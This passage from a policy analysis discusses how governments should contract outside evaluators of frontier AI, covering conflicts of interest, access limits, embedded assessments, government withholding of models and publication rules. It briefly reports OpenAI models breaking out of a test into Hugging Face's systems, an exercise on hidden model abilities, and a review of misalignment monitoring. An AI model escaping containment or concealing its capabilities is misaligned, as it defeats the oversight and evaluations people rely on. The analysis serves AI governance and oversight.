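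Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. When the bonuses began, auditors under the new terms increased the pollution they reported by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and with rechecks alone, leniency would still be profitable as long as plants could choose whom to hire.

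### What an AI institute could copy

An outside firm that a developer hires to test its model is in much the same position as auditors under the old Gujarat system. A government could collect a fee from developers, use it to pay evaluators, and decide which evaluator tests which developer's model. An institute buying its own evaluations could choose at random from the qualified suppliers on a framework. The institute should also set a fee that covers thorough elicitation. The fee in the experiment was almost twice what plants usually paid, and a lower one might not have covered the auditors' measurements.

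Random rechecks are harder to copy because AI institutes buy so few evaluations. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team with 15 plants would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) of avoiding one. At the same rate, a supplier that does four AI evaluations a year would have a 41% chance (0.8^4). To deter that supplier equally well, an institute would have to recheck about 57% of its evaluations.

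The accuracy bonus depends most on readings that someone can check. A college could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get roughly the right answer. Two AI evaluators may agree only because both tried too little, so a bonus for agreement could reward two weak tests. It would be safer to use rechecks only to penalize suppliers, by moving a supplier down the list for the next order if a second team with the same access and budget finds something the supplier missed.

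### Suppliers that also work for developers

A government that chooses and pays its own evaluator may still hire one that depends on the developer for income. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of £50,000 on a government evaluation and £400,000 a year on other work for the model's developer. If a harsh report creates a 20% risk of losing that other work, the expected loss in one year is £80,000, which is more than the profit on the evaluation.

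A supplier can depend on a developer for access without taking its money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR and SecureBio as evaluators that have tested model versions with safeguards removed. Only the developer can provide such versions of a closed model, and it may be slower to provide the next one after a bad report. A supplier that writes the government's secret tests could also use what it knows to help a developer prepare for them.

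Banning all such suppliers would be a mistake, because they often know best how to get the most out of a developer's models. Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but it doesn't remove the incentive, so it helps only if the buyer acts on the information.

Excluding suppliers with a conflict of interest is a stronger safeguard, but the broader the rule, the fewer suppliers remain. Suppose five suppliers can test for biological risks, and each has recently worked for two of the five leading developers. A rule that bars suppliers from testing a recent client's model would exclude an average of two suppliers per model and leave three. A rule that bars suppliers that have worked for any developer would exclude all five.

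Rotation looks like a weak safeguard, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. An auditor that must give up one plant still wants the next plant to hire it. Rotation would also force the institute to keep paying for new suppliers to learn its systems. A second evaluator with no ties to the developer is probably a better safeguard, even if it is less expert than the main supplier.

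*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for the whole market. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. A nonprofit body, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

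These rules would strain a small market. Suppose a field has 20 experienced testers, and four of them move between developers and auditors each year. A one-year cooling-off period would keep about a fifth of the field away from the relevant work at any time. Accreditation also costs a five-person nonprofit proportionally more than it costs a large consulting firm. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of auditors must grow quickly without losing quality. They suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single organization has all the expertise. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain business if auditing became routine.

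An institute could start with narrow rules and tighten them as more suppliers appear. For example, it could bar a supplier only from evaluating models made by its recent clients, which would let most experts keep working.

### How access limits the result

No contract with an evaluator can make up for access that the developer refuses. Suppose a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 40% of attempts at random. The evaluator will measure 30%, however skilled its staff or large its budget. In UK AISI's exercise on hidden abilities, the most effective technique was to train the model on correct answers, which an evaluator cannot do if it can only send prompts.

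Access also affects what an evaluator can conclude about the developer's precautions. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

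Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based partly on how much an auditor must rely on the company's word. They judge that current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Embedded assessments would go further than most current tests by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Working on site is not enough, however, if the terms of access leave out important evidence. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, spent six days at OpenAI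 investigating how its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on these terms in advance. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. To protect its secrets, the developer could vet the evaluators, limit what they take off site and require a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, but a developer that has only made a promise can still set the terms or end the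 arrangement if it becomes uncomfortable.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would create a legal basis for placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The government would also have to find and pay the staff. Placing two evaluators at each of five companies, with salaries of $250,000, would cost $2.5 million a year, a quarter of CAISSI's current budget.

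### Seventeen days without new American models

In September 2026 the US government, which had no contract with UK AISI, interrupted the institute's access to new models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

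Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, saying that the model was available only to certain American organizations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reports that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report. UK AISI could presumably use any publicly released model like any other customer, but it would have lost the chance to report a problem before release.

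The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days between the two newspaper reports are only a rough measure of the interruption, which probably began earlier, since Kelly describes the September refusal as Anthropic's second in a month. For the first week, UK AISI could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests anyway, because it had paused them after the July incident.

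The institute had a large permanent staff, four years of funding and good relations with the developers, but it still had to wait for access. A British supplier would have had to wait too, and under many contracts the government would have kept paying it in the meantime. The US government's argument has some force, because a model that can find flaws in American power grids is safer if fewer people can use it until operators have fixed them. But delaying British access leaves British systems exposed in the same way, and it excludes the team most likely to notice what the American testers missed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June executive order, which gives the US government exclusive early access, as part of a broader shift toward treating access to frontier AI as a security matter.

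### CAISSI stops publishing

The American center lost much of its freedom to publish that same year. In May, the government took down a web page about the agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The reason was unclear, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. In June, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, links the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office later asked developers to withhold models from Britain, was one of the officials behind the instruction.

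The halt was not complete. On 8 July the center published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Two weeks later came the joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October Scale published the chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center, and in November the center requested comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

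The center continued to publish some findings about foreign models and some advice on methods. But in early November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The center's assessments of Chinese models compare them with American models already on sale, but don't include what the center found in American models before release.

Members of both parties questioned the halt. In a letter of 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, Democratic Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and removing the documents about testing agreements. Khanna also pointed to reports that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although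 the administration had directed it in its AI plan to publish such evaluations where appropriate. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September for answers.

On 19 August, Commerce also weakened its scientific integrity policy, which covers the department and its agencies and might have protected the center's scientists. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration. That letter is mainly about economic and census statistics, but a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) names NIST among the agencies whose work is at risk. Neither letter gives an example of officials altering an AI evaluation.

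The rules of the new classified testing process are secret too. The White House planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outside researchers therefore cannot judge whether the tests are valid, and suppliers that might have offered better ones do not know what the government needs.

### Secrecy and publication

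The security case for secrecy is strongest for the details of an evaluation. A report that explains which prompts defeat a model's safeguards gives instructions to anyone who wants to misuse the model. Publishing the test questions lets developers train on them. Even a bare statement that one model is much better than others at breaking into networks could help attackers choose which to use, at least until the developer strengthens that model's safeguards.

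Secrecy may also help an institute get access. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing report could refuse to take part or provide a weaker version of the model. Charnock and colleagues recognize that developers may fear legal trouble or damage to their reputation. Secrecy matters less for access to Chinese models with published weights, because an institute can test them without permission. That may be one reason the American center continued to publish assessments of those models.

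Publication lets outside researchers find mistakes and gives suppliers a reputation to protect. Budd argues that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues on democratic grounds that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews powerful AI. In an August letter to the administration, senators wanted a public framework set out in law so that companies and their customers would know the rules (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

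Most of the security concerns justify removing details or delaying a report rather than hiding its conclusion. The worry about cooperation is more serious, but there is some evidence against it. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report even though it had relied on the company for unpublished material. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the White House told the center to stop publishing. This evidence covers only two companies, and both have reasons to look open. A developer with a worse safety record might well refuse to cooperate.

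### Clauses to put in the agreements

A supplier's contract does not bind the developer, so a government needs matching terms in a separate agreement with the developer. It should settle both documents before a model arrives, when nobody is under pressure to accept whatever the developer offers. The periods in the table are starting points for negotiation.

| Subject | Agreement with the developer | Contract with the supplier |
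|---|---|---|
| Access | Provide a version without safeguards, a way to train it further, and enough runs and days; start the clock when access works; explain any refusal in writing | List in the report any access the developer refused; agree on a rate for time lost waiting |
| Data rights | Do not train on the tests or keep the prompts; preserve the tested version for a year | Give the government the tests, tools and logs as the work proceeds; do not resell secret questions |
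| Conflicts | Disclose payments to evaluators; object to a supplier only on stated security grounds | Disclose income from developers and any job talks with them; do not test models from a client of the past 12 months without a written waiver |
| Repeat testing | Give a second evaluator the same access | Accept random rechecks at a published rate; keep records that let another team repeat the work |
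| Publication | Correct factual errors within 14 days; request deletions only under a named exception | Publish the findings after a fixed period unless the government cites a named exception |

The access terms should also protect evaluators from lawsuits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. A developer could give similar protection by promising not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed limits.

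The publication clause needs a short list of exceptions: information that would materially help an attacker, secret test questions, classified intelligence, and trade secrets that the findings do not depend on. An exception for a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed should expire after, say, 90 days unless the government renews it in writing. Embarrassment to the developer or the government should not be grounds for an exception. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any deletion affects the conclusions. Even when most of a report must stay secret, the government can publish the model's name, the dates of the test, the risks covered and any access the evaluator was refused.

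Clauses that protect the right to publish work less well against the government that signed them. The government can classify a report or tell its own staff not to publish. A supplier with a contractual right to publish is harder to silence than a civil servant, but it may withhold findings to win the next contract. The law could require an institute to send its full findings to a legislative committee with the necessary clearance, much as the Pentagon's test office must report to Congress.
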